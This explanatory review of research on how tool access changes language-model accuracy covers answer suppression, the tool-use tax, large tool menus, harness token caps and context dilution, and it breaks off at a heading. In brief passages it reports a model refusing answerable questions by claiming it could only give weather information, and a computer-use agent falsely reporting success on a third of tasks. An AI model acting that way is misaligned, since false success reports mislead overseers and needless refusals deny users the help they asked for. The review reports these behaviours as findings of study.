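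For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions on ten topics, with one tool for each topic. The weather tool, for example, looks up current conditions. One question in each pair needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other does not ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?").

Six models answered the questions that needed no tool, once without a tool and once with the subject's tool available. The prompt contained no instruction to use or avoid the tool. The models got 98.2 percent of the questions right without the tool and 63.5 percent when it was available.

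| Model | Correct, no tool (%) | Correct, tool offered (%) | Called the tool (%) | Correct, tool offered plus an instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 97.6 |

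Flash-Lite lost 380 answers but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 341 of the losses happened without a call. For example, it correctly identified an anemometer, which measures wind speed, when it had no tool, but replied that it could only provide weather information when the weather tool was available. Llama, by contrast, called the tool on three questions out of four, so unnecessary calls could account for most of its losses.

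Paturi and colleagues call this answer suppression. They think some models treat the tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer. As evidence, they note that the biggest losses came in subjects where the tool does something close to what the question requires. When given a tool for definite integrals, the median model got only 37 percent of the indefinite integrals right. But measurement doesn't fit this pattern. It had the highest median of any subject, at 91 percent, even though a unit converter does something very close to what "How many metres are in one kilometre?" requires.

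A slightly different explanation is that a model given only a weather tool infers that it is working as a service that only handles weather. In both explanations, the suppression comes from the model misjudging its job, not from the extra text in the context making thinking harder. If either is right, a command shell should cause much less suppression, because it doesn't suggest any particular subject.

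The added instruction supports this kind of explanation. Paturi and colleagues describe it as one sentence, although it is four. It tells the model that tools are optional and don't limit what it may answer, and that it should answer directly when the tool doesn't suit the question. With it, the average rose from 63.5 to 88.0 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the loss, so the models evidently still had the knowledge.

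The instruction also made some models worse at questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 72.4 percent of those questions instead of 94.4, and its share of correct answers fell from 84.6 to 79.8 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share fell from 95.4 to 86.8 percent. But Llama rose from 35.0 to 87.2 percent and Flash-Lite from 78.8 to 95.8, so the six-model average on these questions improved by more than eight points. Developers using one of the two models that never had the problem would see a small loss in accuracy and no benefit from the instruction.

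The researchers also tested whether an earlier, successful tool call in the same conversation would help. With that call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but lost another 232 that they had kept. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of this switching may be chance, but the drops of 30 points or more are much too large to be explained that way.

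### A calculator that returns nothing

The tools in that experiment were irrelevant by design. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Tools All We Need?* that accuracy fell even with a relevant tool. They gave models a calculator and problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. They made most of the problems harder by adding distracting sentences, such as one about Marcus, who sold clips to other customers last summer.

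They then went from no tools to a working tool in small steps:

1. **Plain reasoning.** The model works through the problem in writing, with no tools.
2. **Format only.** The prompt has the style of a tool-using agent's, but there is still no tool.
3. **Empty calculator.** The model can call the calculator, but gets back a placeholder instead of a result.
4. **Working calculator.** The calls return real results.

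Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, solved 85.44 percent of the problems with plain reasoning, 84.84 with the format only, 30.64 with the empty calculator and 52.08 with the working one. The total change is the sum of the three steps:

−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the format and the calling procedure the tool-use tax. By this accounting, real results from the calculator raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 21 points, but the format and calling procedure lowered it by 55. The other two models had smaller but still large losses.

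| Task | Model | Format | Empty tools | Real results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

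Total accuracy losses were small on HotpotQA, where questions require combining facts from several passages and the tools search and read the supplied text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can make up for a poor search with partial evidence or with what it already knows, whereas one bad step in an arithmetic problem makes the answer wrong.

On the original GSM8K problems, without the distracting sentences, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by even more, from 91.0 percent with plain reasoning to 51.2 percent with the working calculator. The distracting sentences therefore do not explain the loss.

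### Capability overlap and the gate

According to Zhang and colleagues, the working calculator's results could not make up for the loss because they mostly helped with problems the model could already solve. They call this capability overlap. Qwen3-4B solved 673 problems with the working calculator but not with the empty one, and it had solved 603 of those, or 89.6 percent, with plain reasoning. The overlap was 94.0 percent for Qwen3-32B and 95.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

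These overlap figures mostly reflect how easy the arithmetic was. Plain reasoning solved 85.4 percent of all the problems, so even a random sample would have shown an overlap of about 85 percent. The measure is more informative on HotpotQA. There, GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.1 percent of all questions without tools but only 32 of the 57 that real tool results rescued, so those tools did help with questions the model found hard.

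The researchers also tried to fix this with a small classifier that acts as a gate when the agent is about to submit its answer. They trained it to recognise cases where the agent fails but plain reasoning would have succeeded. When the classifier predicts such a failure, the harness prompts the agent to check its work and make at least one more tool call.

On problems not used for training, the gate raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64 to 69.12 percent. Accuracy reached 74.88 percent when the harness also prompted the model to reason in words before calling the tool again. Qwen3-32B gained only about four points, and GPT-4.1-mini gained less than one. All three models still did better with plain reasoning than with the gate (82.64 percent for Qwen3-4B), so removing the calculator would have been simpler and more effective.

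A gate could also act before the first tool call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can predict whether a model needs a tool from the model's internal activity before it writes anything. Steering models with this signal cut tool calls by 38 percent, which saves money, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.7 percent, so it doesn't recover lost answers.

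### What the empty tool measures

The 54-point loss is probably a poor estimate of how much having a calculator lowers accuracy. The plain condition's prompt includes an instruction to think step by step before writing anything else. The tool-using agent's prompt requires the calculator for all arithmetic, forbids mental arithmetic, and puts the final answer before the explanation. With an empty calculator, the model can't both follow these instructions and solve the problem.

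Some of the 21-point gain from real results therefore only reverses damage that the empty calculator caused. It is better to compare the format-only condition directly with the working calculator, which puts Qwen3-4B's loss at 32.76 points. That is still very large, but the ban on mental arithmetic and the order of the answer may account for much of it.

The errors offer some support for this. In 700 of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 wrong answers with the working calculator, the agent made too few calculations to reach the solution. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the model asked it to compute, and Qwen3-4B scored 89.20 percent. The model could evidently make a call, read the result and fill in the form. It had trouble deciding what to calculate, which reasoning in words helps with. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24 percent in this condition, below its 90.72 percent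 with plain reasoning. It may sometimes have asked for an intermediate step, received the final answer and carried on calculating.

An experiment with images shows even more clearly that a tool that does nothing can be a misleading baseline. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about high-resolution pictures, with a tool that crops and enlarges part of the picture. Qwen3-VL scored 53.0 percent without the tool, 40.0 when it could see the schema but the harness blocked the tool, and 61.2 with the tool working. Decomposing these scores as Zhang and colleagues do would give a loss of 13 points from adding the blocked tool and a gain of 21 from letting it work. Ma and colleagues reject the blocked tool as a baseline because blocking it is an artificial constraint and would make the tool look more useful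 than it is.

They measured the schema's effect another way, by counting questions that a model answered correctly without the tool but got wrong when a working tool was available and it didn't call it. For Qwen3-VL, these were only about 1 percent of questions before any further training. A working tool can lower accuracy more when the model is unfamiliar with it. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with no previous training with this tool, was more sensitive to the schema, and its score fell from 48.4 percent without the tool to 42.2 percent with it.

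### Harder mathematics and different wording

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, nearly repeated the empty-calculator test, using empty tools that return "no information". They left out GSM8K because two of their models already scored 95 and 97 percent on it, and used 336 problems from the harder MATH-500 instead. Their prompt allows up to six tool calls but doesn't require any.

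| Model | Reasoning, no tools (%) | Empty tools (%) | Working tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85 | 84 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 79 | 82 |
| Phi-4 | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 77 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80 | 65 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 20 | 30 |

Qwen3-8B lost three points with empty tools, while the closely related Qwen3-4B lost 54. The comparison is loose because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that the larger loss was largely due to the prompt used in that test. However, working tools lowered the scores of four of the six models by 8 to 26 points and raised none by more than one.

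Some of the damage came from repeated calls to useless tools. On questions about financial tables, four of the six models kept calling the empty tools until they hit the six-call limit, in 17 to 68 percent of attempts. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes another problem, in which models replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information" when a tool returned nothing.

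Tools were very useful when a program could answer the whole question. On questions such as how many rings a molecule has, they raised the six models' accuracy from 46–57 percent to 75–100 percent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly study how much these comparisons depend on the wording of the prompt. They asked every question in five ways with the same meaning. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule. With four of the wordings, it called the counting tool and answered correctly each time. With the other, which puts the molecule before the question, it counted without the tool and got the answer wrong.

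Small changes in the prompt's wording can nearly stop a model from using tools. Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3 percent of attempts when the prompt asked for just the letter of the answer, and in at least 61 percent under every other wording. Model rankings changed as a result. In 4 of 15 pairs of models on the molecule questions, one model led by more than five points under one wording and trailed by more than five under another. No pair reversed like this without tools. When the three models tested used their own tool-calling format instead of writing calls as plain text, they called a tool on practically every molecule question, and tools no longer made them more sensitive to wording on those questions.

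The two main experiments don't report results for several equivalent wordings, so the exact sizes of their effects are specific to the prompts the researchers used. The instruction that Paturi and colleagues added gives some idea of how much wording can matter, since its four sentences changed Llama's score by 45.6 points.

### Evidence from newer models

All nine models in the two main experiments are small or superseded. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment in full on a frontier model, but several partial tests exist.

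The closest evidence comes from *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on describing people, places and other things that users had mentioned in real chats. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without web search, 0.86 when it had to search, and 0.85 when it could choose. Offering the tool therefore made no difference to its average score. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each question would have given 0.94, so searching changed many individual answers for better or worse, though part of that gap comes from having two tries.

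Search hurt GPT-OSS-120B mainly on questions it could already answer well. With search, the model did worse on 48 of the 150 questions it had answered well alone, and better on 154 of the other 350. Some answers that happened to be good the first time would probably have got worse on any second attempt, but the pattern fits the idea of capability overlap.

Wu and colleagues also tested a calculator on GSM-Hard, which uses large numbers to make school arithmetic problems harder. Three models with around 30 billion parameters scored one or two points lower when they called the calculator on most problems than when they could use it on only a fifth. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell from 14 percent to 2 percent. Easy arithmetic therefore doesn't fully explain why calculators fail to help, at least for models of these sizes. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) found only weak gains from tools in mathematics,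 although running code sometimes shortened the models' written reasoning.

Other tests of recent models show little sign that tools generally lower accuracy. *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026) had six models use a tool to read patients' charts one section at a time. Five scored 2.5 to 20.3 points higher than when they answered in a single reply, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 percent. Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. On 45 hard programming tasks, the number it solved stayed within one of its result with the full setup. A test of that size could detect a loss of 30 points, but not a loss of a few points.

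The format of a tool call still matters for some recent models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared calls written as structured data, the usual format, with calls written as program code. Two GPT-5.6 models scored 10.6 points higher with code, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same with both, and three older or smaller OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code. The study didn't test models without tools, so it can't show whether either format lowers scores compared with plain reasoning.

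Reasoning before acting may matter more than a model's age. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) added MCP tools to an agent that operates a computer and varied only the model. The tools raised the success rate of a model that reasons at length before acting and lowered that of one that does not. The model without reasoning often ignored useful tools and wrongly reported success on 33 percent of tasks, compared with 22 percent for the reasoning model. Similarly, telling the agent to reason in words recovered some of the loss on GSM8K. Recent models still have a separate weakness. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), wrong search results led four of them to abandon between 33 and 40 percent of their correct answers.

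### How to settle it

A decisive test would apply the same decomposition to frontier models, with a few corrections. Every condition would let the model reason before answering, and none would forbid working without the tool. An unavailable tool would return a clear error so that the model continues without it. Each condition would use several prompt wordings.

The test also needs tasks that the models cannot do unaided, where tools can help most. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), for example, Claude Opus answered 90.8 percent of questions about company finances with tools that query a financial database, and 19.8 percent with web search alone. But an empty tool cannot be used to measure overhead on such tasks, because there is hardly any accuracy to lose. When *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) disabled code execution partway through a long symbolic calculation, accuracy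 on the next step was between 0 and 0.4 percent.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski have already used a better comparison for these tasks with smaller models. They put the tool's result directly in the prompt, so the model didn't have to call the tool. On the molecule questions, Phi-4 scored 98 percent this way and 75 percent when it had to make the call itself, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 100 percent both ways. The difference between the two scores is the accuracy lost by having to obtain the result, with no broken tool to distort it. If frontier models show no such difference on hard tasks, and keep their accuracy on easy ones when an unneeded tool is present, then the loss is a problem of particular models and prompts. A loss of several points that persisted across prompt wordings would mean that even a good tool can lower accuracy, and that a harness should offer it only when the task needs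 it.

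## Is the damage done by the number of tools or by the length of the context?

A single unneeded tool can lower some models' accuracy, and working agents often have dozens. Each added tool gives the model another option and lengthens the context with its schema. In *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), going from 8 tools to 128 lengthens the schemas from 3,481 bytes to 55,176. The number of options and the amount of text both grow about sixteenfold, so either could be the cause if accuracy falls.

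Context dilution is the proposed loss of accuracy when the relevant text becomes a smaller share of the context. Action-space complexity is the proposed loss of accuracy when a model must choose among more actions, or among more similar ones. A developer can reduce dilution by shortening the tool descriptions while keeping every tool, but this will do little if the choice itself is hard. In that case, the developer has to remove tools or make them easier to tell apart.

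### How attention gets diluted

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weight the earlier pieces of text when it computes the next one. Each piece gets a score s, and its share of the attention is

share of item i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)).

Suppose one relevant item scores 5 and every irrelevant item scores 0. The relevant item has a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each irrelevant item has a weight of 1. Among 1,000 irrelevant items, the relevant one gets 148/1,148 of the attention, or 13 percent. Among 10,000, it gets 148/10,148, or 1.5 percent. To stay at 13 percent, its score would have to rise from 5 to about 7.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the score advantage must grow with the logarithm of the number of items to keep the same share of attention.

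A confusing option causes a different problem. If we add a near-duplicate with the same score of 5 to the first 1,000 items, the relevant item's share falls only from 13 to 11 percent. But the duplicate gets the same share, so these scores don't distinguish it from the right item.

Real models have many attention mechanisms, in parallel and in layers, and training can make their scores much sharper than in this example. A small share may also do no harm. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard the irrelevant items' contribution after the weighting, leaving its output unchanged. But models also give a lot of attention to text because of its position. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a bias towards the beginning and end of the context, and a tendency to use the first few tokens as a "sink" for spare attention. In one 4,096-token sample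 of an agent's work, a conventionally trained model gave only 13.5 percent of its attention to the content.

*LongGuard* (2026) measured dilution in models that screen text for unsafe material and found that attention to the unsafe passage shrank as the harmless text around it grew. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage to offset this, it got more attention at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the total length was not the problem. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes two ways designers can change the attention mechanism. One multiplies attention scores by a factor that grows with context length, and the other picks a shortlist of documents first.

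### The same problem in a longer text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, varied the length of the context without changing the problem. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. They separately asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2 percent lower than without the filler.

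They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing distracting. For the two small open models, they also masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, masked filler | Mistral 7B, masked filler | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
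| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

Masked text gets no attention, so dilution cannot explain the losses with masked filler. The only difference from the short version is that the evidence and question are further apart. Du and colleagues suspect that training left the models worse at handling distant positions. But distance isn't the whole explanation, because Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17 when the spaces came before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question.

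The larger commercial models lost much less. All of these models are now old. The figures reported for a Claude model are identical on two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

These lengths are realistic for agents. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic example in which 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. But a tool menu also requires the model to choose among tools, which filler does not.

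### Longer descriptions and similar options

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing the effects of tool count and context length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were given a request and had to pick the right skill from a list. A skill is a short description with instructions for carrying out a task, so choosing one is much like choosing a tool.

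In one experiment, the number of skills stayed fixed while the instructions for each grew from about 30 tokens to 100 and then 300. With 150 skills, that is a total of about 4,500 tokens at the shortest length and 45,000 at the longest. Accuracy was about the same at all three lengths, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. If the longer context were doing the damage by diluting the relevant information, accuracy should have clearly dropped.

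Making the skills more similar lowered accuracy, even with the number of skills unchanged. Both models chose correctly every time from 20 distinct skills. When the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones, such as "Add all numbers together" and "Compute the mean of all values", accuracy was 18 to 30 points lower.

Li also found that accuracy stayed above 90 percent up to about 20 skills and fell to around 20 percent at 200. Li compares this drop to the limits of human memory. But the number of skills, the length of the text and the similarity between skills all rose together in that experiment. The 200 skills were in 40 categories of five. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20 percent, which is roughly what both models scored. The drop may therefore be due more to near-duplicate skills than to any limit on the number of options.

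The order of the tools can also affect an agent's results. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, normally shows each agent a filtered list of tools in alphabetical order. Gemini 2.5 Pro used tools less when it could see all 158. Shuffling the filtered list also substantially changed its results, even though the tools and the amount of text stayed the same.

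### When a shorter menu does worse

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, tested tool lists with many plausible wrong choices. Four models carried out 102 simulated calendar, email and file tasks. The 100 tools included near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and tools that were useful only later in the task. For example, the agent must find a dentist appointment before it can move it. Six rules determined which tools the model saw at each step.

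| Tools shown | Average number per step | Tasks completed (%) | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83 | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72 | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61 | 2.36 |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65 | 1.98 |
| Every tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99 | 0.03 |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |

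Models did much worse with the five-tool menu than with the full one, which suggests that neither the number of tools nor the length of the text was the main problem. The drop probably happened because matching on keywords often left out the tool the agent needed. The rule based on available inputs shouldn't leave that tool out, since the correct next tool must have its inputs available. Yet models also did worse with the six or so tools this rule selected than with all 100. Seeing the later tools may help a model work out the steps of the job, though Babu and Iyer did not test this.

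The 99 percent scores are weak evidence of how well models choose tools, because a search program had already worked out the next step. With one visible tool, the model only had to fill in the arguments. Two of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite, completed every task even with all the tools visible. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained the most, going from 48 percent with all the tools to 94 percent with one.

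### From 8 tools to 128

ToolBottleneckBench has the most detailed evidence on large tool menus. Its agents answer questions about invented business records, such as whether to escalate an overdue case. The extra tools closely resemble the ones the agent needs, but they apply to a different workspace, region or collection. The request specifies the right workspace, region or collection, so a careful reader can always identify the correct tools.

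Xu and colleagues tested 21 configurations, each a combination of model, provider and harness settings. Going from 8 visible tools to 128 lowered success by an average of 12.3 points (95 percent interval 9.9 to 14.6). In those runs, the harness hid the extra tools once the agent had called a correct one. When all the tools stayed visible throughout, success fell by 17.5 points.

Most of the loss came from the harness, which capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, including reasoning for many models, and ended the run if a reply hit the cap. This happened in 1.6 percent of runs with 8 tools and 13.6 percent with 128. Of the 411 runs that ended this way with 128 tools, 391 ended before the agent had called any tool, so choosing the wrong tool was not what ended them.

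The researchers then repeated the experiment with a cap of 16,384 tokens for the six configurations that hit the limit most often.

| Configuration | Runs cut off, 128 tools, low cap (%) | Effect of larger menu, low cap (points) | Effect of larger menu, high cap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 69.8 | −61.8 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.9 | −62.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 51.4 | −46.5 | −4.2 |
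| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37.5 | −35.1 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.9 | −29.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 30.6 | −26.4 | −4.2 |
| All six | – | −43.7 | −2.7 |

A smaller increase in the cap could have made it wrongly seem unimportant. In a separate test at 4,096 tokens, two of these configurations still had more than a fifth of their large-menu runs cut off, and their average loss fell only from 23.6 points to 21.3.

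The cap does not explain the whole loss, since the remaining 2.7 points are statistically distinguishable from zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with the larger menu, although the cap ended fewer than 1 percent of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better with the larger menu when the harness narrowed the menu after the first correct call, and the cap ended none of those runs. With the full menu visible throughout, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.7 points. The researchers did not test a higher cap with the full menu, so the cause of that loss is unknown.

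The experiment also doesn't show why a larger menu made the replies longer. Among the configurations that report their reasoning separately, 120 of the 171 first replies that hit the cap contained only reasoning, though most of these came from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models may have been comparing more candidates or working through more text.

The effect was much weaker on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark. Showing every tool instead of the intended selection lowered success by 2.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 7.0 to a gain of 0.5, and used about 17,000 more tokens. Adding ten irrelevant tools lowered success by only 0.5 points. Neither loss was distinguishable from zero. The large loss on ToolBottleneckBench may therefore depend on its near-identical tools and tight cap.

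### Limits that look like mistakes

The harness ended 91.5 percent of the failed runs that Xu and colleagues graded, either because they hit a limit or because success had become impossible. Only 5.5 percent ended with the agent reaching a wrong conclusion. The agent made no tool calls in any of the 849 failures that their automatic grader labelled as tool selection errors. The grader used that label because choosing the right tools was the first requirement those runs had missed.

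Hitting a token limit can also look like a sudden loss of ability. In one test, the agent had to follow a chain of records to find the facts. Success was 91.2 percent when this took 2 calls, 87.5 percent with 6, 85.0 percent with 14 and zero with 30. Each run had a budget of 128,000 tokens, including text resent with every call, and 69 of the 80 runs on the 30-call chain exceeded it. With a larger budget, success might have continued to decline gradually.

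Large tool menus use up a token budget faster. With the full menu always visible, the average run used 15,714 prompt tokens with 8 tools and 37,659 with 128. A developer who sees failures rise after connecting a service should therefore check how the runs ended before blaming the model's choice of tools.

### Tools that get in each other's way

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses "tool-space interference" to describe tools that work well separately but make an agent less effective when combined. For example, an agent might have access to GitHub through a web browser, a command line and an MCP service. If it changes branch in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and permission to use the MCP service does not log it in to the website. Shorter schemas wouldn't fix these mismatches, which can happen with only three tools.

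Microsoft Research surveyed 1,470 MCP services. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. The researchers found 775 tools whose names were also used elsewhere, and 32 services had a tool called "search". Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* that model providers reject a request containing two tools with the same name, so each harness needs its own way of renaming them. Names such as `web_search` and `google_search` are distinct but still easy to confuse.

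The survey also found that a tool's results can lengthen the context far more than its schema does. The median result was 98 tokens, but one tool returned an average of 557,766. The researchers did not measure how often any of these problems made an agent fail.

The experiments don't support a universal limit on the number of tools, although developers often hear that an agent should have no more than 20. On ToolBottleneckBench, the success of the eight configurations that never hit the cap changed by less than 3 points between 8 and 128 tools when the menu narrowed after the first correct call. But GPT-4o lost accuracy with only 20 skills when they came in similar pairs. OpenAI recommends fewer than 20 tools but calls this "just a soft suggestion", and its limit of 128 is a rule of its service, not a measurement of what models can handle.

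In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that scores fell by an average of 9.5 percent when six models used MCP tools on 25 existing test sets. They report that input grew by a factor of 3.25 to 236.5, though the smallest increase in their own token counts is about fourfold.

More input did not consistently mean a larger loss. On the programming tests, Qwen-2.5's input grew about 54-fold, and its score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 0.79 to 0.38. GPT-4's input grew about 136-fold, but its MBPP score rose from 0.78 to 0.80. Claude 4 had the largest increase, on general-knowledge questions, and lost only 2 and 4 points on the two test sets. The researchers told the models to use the tools and analysed only the runs in which they did, so the results are evidence about using retrieved material on tasks that may not need it, not about seeing a longer list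 of tools.

### Three repairs and how they fail

The harness can search a large catalogue and show the model only the tools it is most likely to need. But if the search misses a required tool, even a perfect model will fail. In ToolBottleneckBench, with 2,048 tools and a shortlist of 16, a simple word-matching search included all the required tools only 19.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for a search that chose the service first and then ranked its tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites evidence that standard search methods are notably worse at finding tools than at finding documents.

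A longer list is less likely to omit the right tool, but it brings back the original problem. *The 99% Success Paradox* discusses document searches in which a list of 100 results almost always included what the model needed, yet the model's accuracy fell by 10 to 16 points.

Hiding the extra tools after the first correct call raised success on ToolBottleneckBench by 4.9 points over leaving the full menu visible. However, the harness used the answer key to decide which tools to keep. Hiding tools at that point is also too late for an agent that hits the cap before its first call, as nearly all of the cut-off agents did. The one-tool menu that Babu and Iyer tested avoids that delay, but a developer has to specify what every tool requires and produces. If a tool fails unexpectedly, the agent may not be able to see the tool it needs in order to recover.

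The model can write a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result. To find the distance between two places, for example, the program looks up both sets of coordinates and does the calculation, so the coordinates never enter the context. In *HyperTool*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to work this way and raised its average accuracy on MCP tasks from 15.7 to 35.3 percent. Some of that gain came from the training itself, since a version they trained to make ordinary tool calls scored 24.2 percent.

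*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared ordinary tool calls with calling tools through code on 119 simulated office tasks, using 42 tools and no extra training. In the code version, the model searches for tools as it needs them, so their schemas aren't all in the context.

| Model | Ordinary calls (%) | Code, with descriptions of results (%) | Code, without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
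| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Code used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens. But to write a program that processes a result, the model has to know the result's format before seeing it. When Rai removed the short descriptions of what each tool returns, Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with ordinary calls. Many real services may not provide such descriptions.

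Code helped most with very large catalogues. With 2,000 tools, Qwen completed nine of ten tasks using code but none using ordinary calls, whose schemas no longer fitted in its context. Rai also tried adding a small model to pick the tools first, but this had no statistically reliable benefit, and at 2,000 tools the search behind it found all the required tools only 44 percent of the time. Code reduces both the schemas and the intermediate results in the context, so its success doesn't show whether the number of tools or the length of the context caused the damage.

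### An experiment that would separate the causes

No published study appears to have varied the number of tools and the length of the text independently in a working agent. ToolBottleneckBench could be adapted to do this. Its schemas average about 430 bytes, so researchers could compare the following four menus.

| Number of tools | About 13,800 bytes in total | About 55,200 bytes in total |
|---|---|---|
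| 8 | 1,700 bytes per tool | 6,900 bytes per tool |
| 128 | 110 bytes per tool | 430 bytes per tool |

A test could compare four menus, with either 8 or 128 tools and either a shorter or a longer text. Each tool would have the same brief description in all four, with neutral padding to make up the length. If the length of the context is the cause, success should fall when the text gets longer, even with only 8 tools. If the number of tools is the cause, success should fall from 8 tools to 128, even when the total length is the same. If each change lowers success, and making both together lowers it by more than the sum of the separate losses, then each problem makes the other worse.

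Researchers would run the comparison twice, once with clearly different tools and once with near-duplicates. They would keep the needed tools in the same positions in the context, because position can affect accuracy. They would also set the cap on replies high enough that it almost never ended a run, and record how much the model reasoned before its first call. With open models, they could also mask the padding to separate the effect of dilution from that of distance.

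Li's results suggest that near-duplicates would cause the largest loss and padding the smallest, at least for models that handle long contexts well. In that case, merging overlapping tools and giving the rest clearer names would help more than shortening their descriptions. If 128 clearly different tools still caused a loss at the same total length, even a well-organised set of tools would have to be smaller.

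## Does information survive repeated reading and rewriting?

Even an agent with a few clearly named tools can lose information if its work passes through the model many times. In a read-write cycle, the model reads stored content, changes it and writes it back. The cycle is lossy if it also changes content that should have stayed the same, such as the other paragraphs of a report when the user asked only for a new one.

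An agent can lose content if it reads only part of a file or reads it too early. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that changes a paper's title while a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent saves the full text it read earlier with the new title, overwriting the co-author's revision. If the agent regenerates a whole file, the model has to reproduce thousands of tokens that should stay the same, and it may alter any of them. If the model outputs only the change, the harness may put it in the wrong place. A summary of the agent's history can also leave out a detail that matters later. These failures often produce no error message.

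### Ten round trips

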